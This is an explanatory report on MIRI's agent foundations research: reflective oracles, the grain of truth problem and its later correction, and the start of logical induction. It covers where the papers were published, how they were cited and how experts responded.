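# Reflective oracles, logical induction and Cartesian frames: where they were published, who cited them and how experts responded

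## What are reflective oracles, logical induction and Cartesian frames, and how is a paper's reception measured?

Reflective oracles (2015), logical induction (2016) and Cartesian frames (2020) are mathematical ideas about idealized agents, which are reasoners and decision-makers simpler than real ones and often far more powerful. Most of the people who developed these ideas worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The work is part of agent foundations, research that seeks basic mathematical accounts of reasoning, choice and agency in the hope that they will help make advanced AI safe.

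Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI (2024) says in its own history that it turned to making such AI safe around 2003 and began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into engineering-heavy research, which its leaders later judged to have largely failed, and since 2023 it has prioritized policy and public communication. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, including Scott Garrabrant, a central figure in both logical induction and Cartesian frames. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that month that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. In 2026 MIRI publishes policy memos and runs a news channel called AI StopWatch.

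### The problems behind the mathematics

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a standard theoretical model of a perfect learner. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute what AIXI does, however, so its list of possible environments includes none that contain another AIXI. This doesn't matter when the environment is a maze or a video game. But when the environment does contain a second AIXI, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that theorems which assume the true environment is on the list no longer apply. Replacing AIXI with ordinary programs doesn't solve the problem, because if two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

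Reflective oracles address the problem of predicting agents as powerful as oneself. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It may answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, agents that use a reflective oracle and treat one another as ordinary parts of the environment end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

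Agents of this kind still have unlimited time to think. In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of open problems from MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) count this among the major limitations of reflective oracles, because an agent with unlimited processing power knows every consequence of its own beliefs. Real reasoners don't know every consequence of theirs, so a mathematician may accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether a conjecture follows from them. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic has already fixed but which nobody has yet worked out. Textbook probability theory doesn't allow for it, because anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of every theorem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that starting with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and updating them with each new proof produces beliefs that swing wildly instead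 of settling on reasonable estimates.

Logical induction replaces the perfect reasoner with a kind of market. A logical inductor prices each mathematical sentence as if it were a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and revises the prices over time so that no efficient trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. For example, if a remote digit of π is too hard to compute or predict, the inductor learns to price the claim that this digit is a 7 at about ten cents. MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"* describes the method as theoretical rather than practical, because the algorithm is very inefficient, though a computer could in principle run it.

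Both ideas assume that one can say where the agent stops and the world begins. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this assumption with two characters. Alexei, the kind of agent most theories of rational choice describe, plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and never has to think about himself as an object in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it may contain other copies of her, so no fixed line separates her inputs and outputs from everything else.

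Cartesian frames are an attempt to describe agents without fixing the boundary between agent and environment in advance. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair. In an example from Garrabrant's forum post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the agent takes an umbrella or leaves it at home and the environment is rainy or sunny, which gives four possible worlds. Many different frames can be defined over the same worlds, so the agent can be a person, a part of that person or a team.

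Nobody expects to run reflective oracles, logical induction or Cartesian frames as software. Demski and Garrabrant compare their outlook to that of a theoretical computer scientist who studies an abstract model far too slow to run, hoping to learn something that also holds for practical programs. This makes the work's reception harder to judge than that of an AI system, which others can download, test and score. The available evidence is where the papers appeared, who cited or extended them, and what qualified readers wrote about them.

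### Venues and their review

LORI (Logic, Rationality and Interaction), a small meeting for logicians, published a paper on reflective oracles in 2015. LORI was then a workshop, but it was also an archival venue, meaning a journal or conference that reviews papers and keeps them in permanent published proceedings. Many AI workshops keep no such record. A committee of specialists selects LORI's papers, and Springer published those from 2015 as a book, *Logic, Rationality, and Interaction*, with 39 papers in 439 pages. For the 2025 meeting, LORI asked for papers of at most twelve pages on subjects such as belief revision, causality and strategic reasoning. The 2025 volume contains 14 full papers from 47 submissions.

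TARK, short for Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, covers similar topics but includes more game theory and economics. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern started it in 1986, and it meets every two years. Adam Bjorndahl, who chaired the 2025 programme committee, reports in the preface to *Proceedings Twentieth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (2025) that every paper received three independent expert reviews and that the committee accepted 33 of 65 submissions. Reviewers at TARK can see who wrote a paper, so they know whether it comes from a well-known institution. The proceedings are free to read online.

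TARK's acceptance rate of one in two is high compared with those of the large AI conferences, but the rates do not rank the venues by rigour. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, about one in four, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It draws submissions from all of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, whereas few people submit a paper on epistemic game theory to TARK speculatively. A more useful difference is that TARK papers on probability and logic are reviewed by people who work on those subjects. At NeurIPS, such a paper competes for attention with thousands on training neural networks, although NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors label a submission as theory and tells reviewers to judge it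 as such.

NeurIPS and AAAI, the general AI conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, both use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI (2026) assigns three reviewers to each paper, rejects the weakest submissions before their authors can reply, and collects up to five reviews for the rest. AAAI notes that the first round required only two reviews in earlier years. The 2027 meeting also has a special track on AI alignment with its own review criteria. UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, is much smaller than either and specializes in probabilistic reasoning, which is closer to agent foundations than most of what NeurIPS and AAAI publish. It also sends papers to anonymous expert reviewers and publishes archival proceedings.

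Acceptance at any of these venues does not guarantee that a theorem is true. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages and TARK to ten, and both let authors move proofs to an appendix. TARK's limit is meant to let reviewers form an opinion quickly, according to its *Call for Papers*. A favourable review of a long piece of mathematics may therefore mean that experts found the result plausible, new and interesting, without anyone having checked every line.

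arXiv, the public archive where most AI researchers post their papers, has no reviewers in this sense. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, and nobody referees the argument. A paper that exists only there is a preprint. Researchers in AI read and cite preprints freely, so the missing review costs a paper some standing but need not cost it readers.

The remaining outlets are forums. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI where anyone can open an account, and readers vote on posts and argue in the comments. The Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research, only lets approved members post and copies their posts to LessWrong. Some commenters are experts, and their objections can be sharper than a referee's, but no editor makes sure that a competent person has read the piece. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* was published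 as a forum post. It contains definitions, lemmas and theorems like any mathematics paper, and several of its proofs are omitted as trivial.

People have long disputed whether MIRI should rely on forums, and the dispute resurfaced in the comments on MIRI's 2024 strategy post. One commenter asked how publishing on LessWrong fitted with the need to convince outsiders. Another answered that academic publication is far too slow for real-time communication, to which someone replied that MIRI had held its views for decades and had time to wait. They were discussing MIRI's warnings of catastrophe, but the reply applies more strongly to mathematics, because a theorem does not become outdated during peer review.

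### How databases count citations

A work's citation count is the number of documents in a database that list it in their references. Google Scholar, the largest free database, automatically searches the web for documents that look scholarly, including theses, technical reports and preprints, and it usually gives the highest count. It doesn't publish a full list of what it covers. Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines publishers' records with reference lists that its software extracts from papers. It also tries to identify the citations that mattered most to the citing paper. OpenAlex, an open catalogue that the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022, relies heavily on records from publishers and archives. It can miss citations when those records lack a reference list, as often happens with preprints.

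Much of the disagreement between databases comes from differences in coverage. Errors also arise when the same work exists as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer report, which a database may list as one item or several. Versions are easy to match when they share a title, but authors often change it. For example, the long 2016 paper on logical induction is called *Logical Induction*, while the short version for TARK is called *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). An author who wants to credit the idea can cite either. A database that lists the two separately divides the citations between them. One that merges them may count an author who cites both only once, whereas adding the two separate figures by hand counts that author twice.

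None of these databases systematically indexes LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so they miss almost all forum posts. Even a ten-thousand-word post extending a theorem adds nothing to the theorem's citation count. A post sometimes gets its own entry when a paper cites it, but that entry stays separate from the entry for any later paper on the same idea. The omission matters much more for agent foundations than for most of machine learning, because much of the discussion of agent foundations takes place on those two sites.

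Suppose a doctoral thesis cites the long logical induction paper, a preprint cites the short one, and a forum post uses the method to prove a new result. Google Scholar might show one citation for each paper. OpenAlex might show none for either, if it lacks the thesis and has no reference list for the preprint. Neither would count the forum post, which is arguably the most serious use of the three. Counts also grow over time, and occasionally shrink when a database merges duplicates, so a count means little without the name of the database and the date it was read.

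### What a count is evidence of

A citation shows that the citing authors knew of a work and thought it worth mentioning. Many citations from unconnected people are fair evidence that a work is visible. Finding out whether they used it requires reading the citing papers, because a database counts a passing mention the same as a paper built on one of the work's theorems. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), cites Demski and Garrabrant for the observation that standard formulations leave out the agent's place inside its environment. It then builds its own model, in which the environment's dynamics simulate the agent. These researchers evidently knew of MIRI's statement of the problem, but the citation doesn't show that they used reflective oracles, logical inductors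 or Cartesian frames.

Authors also cite their own work, often for good reason. For example, the short logical induction paper cites the long one, which adds one to the long paper's citation count even though it has gained no new reader. A stricter measure counts only outside citations, which come from papers with no author who co-wrote the cited work or worked at MIRI when writing the citing paper. This count still includes citations from friends, former colleagues and researchers with the same funders, so it is an upper limit on independent interest.

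Citation counts don't show whether a paper is correct, because people may cite a flawed proof to correct it or overlook a sound theorem for decades. They also don't show whether the mathematics was worth doing, especially when its purpose was to make future AI safer. Answering those questions requires someone to check the proofs and someone able to judge the aim.

Field size also distorts citation comparisons. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted about 160 times as many papers as TARK, and all of those papers cite earlier work. A modest result in machine learning can easily collect more citations than an admired one in epistemic logic, so a fair test of the MIRI work needs theoretical papers with a similar purpose. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), following a survey of alignment research by Kirchner and colleagues, groups agent foundations with causal incentives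 research, which analyses what an AI system has an incentive to learn or control. It places assistance games, in which a machine serves a person's goals without knowing them at first, in a different cluster, with work on systems that learn to act. Causal incentives research is therefore the closer match in subject matter.

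## Where were reflective oracles published, and who has used them?

Reflective oracles are the oldest of the three ideas. Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI developed them with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, to solve a puzzle about perfect reasoners who try to predict each other. Their example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are computer programs with unlimited time and can read each other's source code, each can work out what the other will choose. But whatever pair of choices they arrive at, one of them would do better by switching. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

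Game theorists normally resolve the puzzle by letting players randomize. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and two colleagues accepted this answer but objected that classical game theory starts from a full list of the players, as if players were a special kind of thing, although real players are physical objects like rocks and clouds. They wanted to reach the same equilibrium without the list.

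A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player who has one can predict any ordinary program, but not a second player who also has one, because that player could find out the prediction and do the opposite.

### How a reflective oracle answers

The programs in this theory are probabilistic Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer program that can flip coins. They can also consult the oracle. A query pairs a machine M with a threshold p between 0 and 1, and asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every query:

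- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle must answer 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle must answer 0.

When neither rule applies, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or choose at random. The probabilities in both rules describe what M does when it runs with this same oracle, so the definition is circular and the oracle is called "reflective".

If a machine always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle may give either answer only when p exactly equals the probability of a 1. If the machine may run forever, either answer can be allowed for a range of thresholds. For example, suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.3 and 0 for every threshold above 0.5, but it may give either answer for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

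The hardest case is a machine that queries the oracle about the machine's own output and then does the opposite. Let M make the query (M, 0.5) and output 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1. This is a version of the liar paradox, and an oracle that always gave definite answers could not handle it. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 0.5. The oracle then answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, M outputs 1 half the time, and both rules hold.

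### Why such an oracle exists

The liar machine has a consistent answer, but the definition requires consistent answers to infinitely many queries at once, many of them about machines that query the oracle about one another. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues start with an arbitrary guess of the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each machine outputs 1.

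They then define how to revise a guess. The revised oracle answers the query (M, p) with 1 if the guess gives M a probability above p, and with 0 if the guess gives M a probability below p. If that probability equals p, the revised oracle may answer 1 with any probability. The revised probability for a machine comes from following its computation for one step. For example, a machine that flips a fair coin gets the average of the old guess's values for the two states it might enter. A machine that calls the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by how likely each answer is under the old guess.

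A guess that counts as one of its own revisions is called a fixed point, and every fixed point describes a reflective oracle. The proof that a fixed point exists uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires any mixture of two permitted revisions to be a permitted revision too, so the oracle has to be able to randomize. If it had to give a definite answer when the probability equals the threshold, the only permitted values there would be 0 and 1, and the theorem would not apply. In a related proof in 1950, John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to show that every finite game has an equilibrium.

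To see the connection, take an agent that must choose between action 0 and action 1, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions, and let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle about E with a threshold of one half, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. If action 1 is better, E outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must answer 1, and likewise it must answer 0 if action 0 is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize, and then so does the agent. E can simulate an environment that contains other agents of this kind without looping forever, because each of them makes a single oracle call and stops.

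When two such agents play matching pennies, each must choose heads exactly half the time. If the first chose heads more often, the second would do better with tails and would always choose it. The first would then do better with tails too and would never choose heads, which is a contradiction. The agents therefore play the Nash equilibrium, and the randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys its rules on the agents' queries, and that every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Their proof covers any number of players with two actions each, and they explain how to extend it to more actions. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play, which matters for how realistic the theory is.

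The paper also makes the connection in the other direction, by constructing a game whose equilibria supply consistent answers to every query in a suitable finite set. If there are n queries and each machine calls the oracle at most B times, the game needs n(2B + 1) players. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find this part of a reflective oracle.

### The 2015 papers

MIRI announced two technical reports on reflective oracles on 28 April 2015. The report on game theory went up on arXiv in August as *Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory*. A five-page version by Fallenstein and colleagues, *Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Game Theory in Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the proceedings of LORI, which met in Taipei that October. The preprint is much longer, and its authors describe it as an extended version. Later researchers use it for the existence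 proof, and some cite only the preprint.

The other report is about prediction. MIRI announced in May, in *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015), that the Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a specialist meeting on machines with broad, human-like abilities, had accepted it. Springer publishes the conference's proceedings, and the paper takes up ten pages of the 2015 volume, twice the length of the LORI paper.

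Its subject is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by treating every program as a hypothesis about how the sequence continues. Some programs never produce a next bit, so the predictor needs a halting oracle to avoid running them forever. But a halting oracle only covers programs that do not use a halting oracle themselves, so the predictor cannot include the hypothesis that the sequence depends on a predictor like itself.

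Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, replace the halting oracle with a reflective one. For any machine that might run forever, they build a substitute that always stops. The substitute flips a coin and, on heads, outputs the oracle's answer for the threshold 0.5. On tails, it moves to a threshold of 0.25 or 0.75, depending on that answer, and flips again, closing in on the machine's probability by repeated halving. The predictor draws substitutes at random until it keeps one, keeping each with a probability equal to the chance that it would have produced the bits seen so far. It then uses the next bit from that substitute as its prediction.

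This predictor learns to predict any sequence that a machine with the oracle could generate. One such sequence always continues with whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. An ordinary predictor would fail on it at every step, but the reflective predictor settles on a probability of one half, which is correct. The same construction gives a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds with copies of itself.

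The paper does not claim to describe a realistic agent. Real systems, according to the conference slides, will face logical uncertainty when they predict one another. The paper also states without proof that an agent with a reflective oracle could compute an optimal plan. The proof came a year later, in a paper on a much older question.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a theorem about players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player starts with beliefs about how the others will play, updates those beliefs by the rules of probability, and always chooses the best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually follow. The grain of truth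 problem is to find a large and interesting set of strategies for which this can hold. The set has to contain the best responses of players who are unsure which strategy in the set they are facing.

Small sets are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The set contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever". A player who expects such an opponent does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That strategy is in the set, so the players have a grain of truth.

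The property is fragile, however. It can fail if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. In its announcement of the paper, MIRI considers a player who thinks the opponent will probably always defect but might be playing tit for tat. The player's best strategy may be to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat, but this strategy is not in the set. Adding it creates a need for another strategy, and so on.

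Including every possible strategy doesn't help either, because there are too many for a player to give each one a nonzero probability. A player could do this for all the strategies that a computer program can carry out, but the best response to uncertainty about all of them is generally something that no program can compute. Hutter included this problem in a 2009 list of open questions about AIXI.

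### The 2016 solution

Leike and colleagues consider every environment that a probabilistic machine with a reflective oracle can generate. If a machine might never stop, the oracle's answers determine how to distribute the missing probability, so every machine describes a complete environment. A player's beliefs are a weighted average over all these environments, and they show that this average is itself one of them. They also show that a machine with the oracle can play the best response to any environment in this collection, using a single query to compare two actions, as in the 2015 paper. An environment that contains such players is therefore also in the collection, and every player can give it a nonzero probability.

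The paper by Leike and colleagues also describes a search that can construct a reflective oracle for all queries, which the 2015 existence proof did not provide. At stage k, the search assigns rounded answers to the first k queries, runs the machines in those queries for k steps, and checks whether the answers are consistent so far. If no consistent extension exists, the search goes back and tries different answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles, and the answers approach those of a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore "limit-computable", which means a program can approximate it ever more closely without ever knowing how close it has come. It also follows that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers remove too much information.

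Players who don't know what game they are in may never reach an equilibrium, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second could do better by changing strategy. But each believes that departing from its pattern will probably bring zero reward forever, so neither tries it and neither sees the evidence that would correct this belief.

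The paper's main theorem therefore concerns players who explore by Thompson sampling. Each player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The theorem is that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even if they don't know the game at the start. The players may still be poorly prepared for situations that never arise, since they get no chance to learn about them.

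UAI, a well-regarded AI conference, published the paper in its 2016 proceedings. The lead author came from outside MIRI. The paper only summarizes its results on games with several players and cites *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, for the proofs. MIRI announced that the paper resolved a longstanding open problem in game theory, but the funder that commissioned expert reviews of MIRI's research chose not to send this paper to the reviewers.

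### Corrections to the solution

Leike and Taylor later concluded that their paper had not quite done what MIRI announced, and they returned to the problem with Hutter and Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) still credit the 2016 paper with the first solution to the grain of truth problem, but add that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it. The manuscript is dated September 2024, but later work cites it as a 2025 paper.

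Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about players who know the game and choose the best response to their beliefs. The 2016 paper proved its main result for Thompson sampling instead. It stated that the theorem immediately applied to the players Kalai and Lehrer considered, but it didn't prove this or construct the set of strategies that the theorem needs. It also said that all players must know that the others reason in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Kalai and Lehrer don't require this.

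Wyeth and colleagues supply what was missing, using the set of all strategies that a machine with the reflective oracle can carry out. The difficult step is to find a single strategy in the set that can represent a player's uncertainty about all the others. The natural weights, which favour simple strategies, may add up to less than one, and a machine can't in general work out the shortfall. The solution is a program that uses the oracle to look up its own probabilities as if the shortfall were already filled in. For any strategy in the set, the resulting strategy gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other strategy gives it. A player who expects opponents to play this way therefore never rules out what they actually do.

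With this in place, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. In any computable repeated game, players who choose the best response to these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximizes expected reward never has a positive reason to randomize. The random choices come from the oracle, which may answer either way when two actions are exactly equal in value.

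Several theorems had suggested that no such result was possible. The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for a broad class of repeated games, no set of strategies can meet four conditions together:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.
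- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic strategy whose every action has at least some fixed probability under the randomizing one.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that their set escapes because it breaks the condition on deterministic strategies. They describe a strategy that works through a list of all machines, one per round. Each round, it queries the oracle about what the next machine would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so for each one there is a round in which the strategy they describe is certain to act differently.

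Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each player's rewards. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions are worth exactly the same, and the added noise makes a tie almost impossible. The players then stop randomizing, so either they fail to predict each other or they pass up easy wins. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as rewards, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to produce exact ties. The reply is sound within their framework, but it works partly by excluding the games that cause the problem. An economist who thinks real rewards always contain some noise could still see Foster and Young's point as a limit on what the theorem explains.

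Wyeth and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about their own results, which require all the players to use the same reflective oracle. They find it hard to see how to justify this. Different oracles can lead to different equilibria, so sharing one gives the players a kind of coordination they never had to achieve. They suggest that a shared oracle might be a fair model of people from a common culture or of parts of a single mind, but they call this speculative. They see a stronger case for it in self-prediction, where an agent naturally uses one oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. They apply their results to Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and show that a rich set of strategies can include the agent itself.

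### Use by researchers at Google

The most substantial outside use of reflective oracles is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper that calls them a "landmark mathematical construction" and makes them central to its own theory. Twelve of its thirteen authors belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and the other is Hutter, of Google DeepMind. Some of the twelve also hold posts at universities and institutes such as ETH Zürich, McGill and the Santa Fe Institute.

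In the earlier papers, an agent predicts its environment and treats its own choice as separate, whereas the agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predicts a whole universe that includes its own actions. This changes the recommended behaviour when an agent faces an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects. Under that theory, the agent should defect because its choice has no effect on the copy. The Google researchers' agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it can have good reason to cooperate. Agents of this kind settle into "embedded equilibria", which can include forms of cooperation that a Nash equilibrium rules out.

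For this to work, the agent's hypotheses must include universes that contain agents like itself, which is again the grain of truth problem. The paper solves it in two ways. It extends the reflective oracles of the earlier papers to agents that predict themselves, and it introduces a new device, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any particular machine, whereas the new device answers questions about a single prediction, the weighted average over all machines that can consult the device.

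This alternative was designed to avoid a problem with how reflective oracles treat machines that never stop. A reflective oracle can assign these machines' missing probability arbitrarily to 0 or 1, and the arbitrary amounts enter the agent's beliefs. The new device leaves them out, which brings it closer to Solomonoff's original method and to the learned prediction models of practical AI. However, it requires all agents to start from the same beliefs, whereas reflective oracles allow them to differ. Agents may also consult the device only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The paper presents the device as an alternative with different strengths and leaves combining the advantages of both to future work.

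### How far the idea has travelled

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites the 2015 and 2016 papers from outside the group that wrote them, though it is not entirely independent of them. Hutter, who co-wrote it, also wrote a paper with Wyeth, Leike and Taylor, and Leike and colleagues thanked him for comments in 2016. The paper by Wyeth and colleagues doesn't count as an outside citation, because Leike and Taylor are among its authors.

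The newest application is Kusum (2026), *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, which came from a fellowship project that Wyeth mentored with Aram Ebtekar. It considers sequences that are only partly predictable. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the remaining bits follow no rule that a program could compute. Earlier research had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this simple pattern, and Kusum proves that the reflective version succeeds. The proof takes a rule that predicts some of the bits and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. With a reflective oracle, this combination is itself one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total shortfall against the rule has a limit that depends on how many bits it takes to write the rule down.

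Kusum's paper makes substantial use of the mathematics for a purpose unrelated to games. It meets the definition of an outside citation, although one of the project's mentors is lead author on the paper it relies on most.

The later papers all come from the small group of researchers who study AIXI and related models, because they already wanted a version of AIXI that could reason about other copies of itself, and they had the training to use what MIRI produced.

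Game theorists are the other obvious audience, since the 2015 preprint offers a foundation for classical game theory and the later work addresses a problem from economics. Three arXiv searches in December 2026 found no sign that economists had taken up the idea. They returned six works: the 2015 preprint, the grain of truth paper, Leike's thesis, the paper by Wyeth and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Kusum's project. None lists an author in an economics department or comes from a separate group of computability theorists. The searches did not cover economics journals or working-paper series, where most economists publish, so they could have missed citations there.

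## How does logical induction work, and where was it published?

Logical induction is about reasoners that have limited time and must guess, whereas reflective oracles let agents predict one another only if the agents have unlimited time to think. Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to combine two abilities that MIRI's earlier papers had treated separately. One was recognizing logical relationships, for example that a program can't output both 3 and 4 on the same input. The other was recognizing statistical patterns, for example that about a tenth of the digits of π seem to be 7s. MIRI had simple algorithms for each ability, but they seemed incompatible, which surprised its researchers.

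### Why coherent beliefs include every theorem

Probability theory requires beliefs to be coherent, meaning they must respect logic. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is also true, because in logic an "if" statement holds whenever its conclusion does. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed anything. The same argument works for every theorem.

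To avoid this problem, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 applying the rule only after someone has proved the implication. But this leaves the reasoner without guidance on what to believe before there is a proof, which is when a probability would be useful.

The usual defence of coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued that anyone with incoherent beliefs will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. When the bets are about mathematics, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one fact that the reasoner hasn't worked out. Someone who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the bet at ten cents and be certain of collecting a dollar. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the reasoner would have to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues relax this test. They consider only bookmakers that can work out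 their bets reasonably fast, and they allow these bookmakers to win some money, as long as the winnings don't grow without limit.

### The market and the criterion

A deductive process releases proved sentences day by day. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and lets Dₙ be the set of theorems with a proof of at most n characters.

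Each day, a market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and a program must be able to compute these prices. The price is also the reasoner's probability for the sentence. At a price of 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell a one-dollar share in the sentence for 75 cents.

A trader is a program that places orders in this market. On day n it produces a trading strategy, which is a formula that uses the prices so far to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. A strategy might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The trader doesn't need to interpret the sentence to make money this way. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

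Most sentences are still unproved on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling all sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Each labelling is a world that is plausible on day n, and the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value in it. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits it.

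For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks a limited amount of money. After that, it gains 50 cents a day for certain, so it exploits the market.

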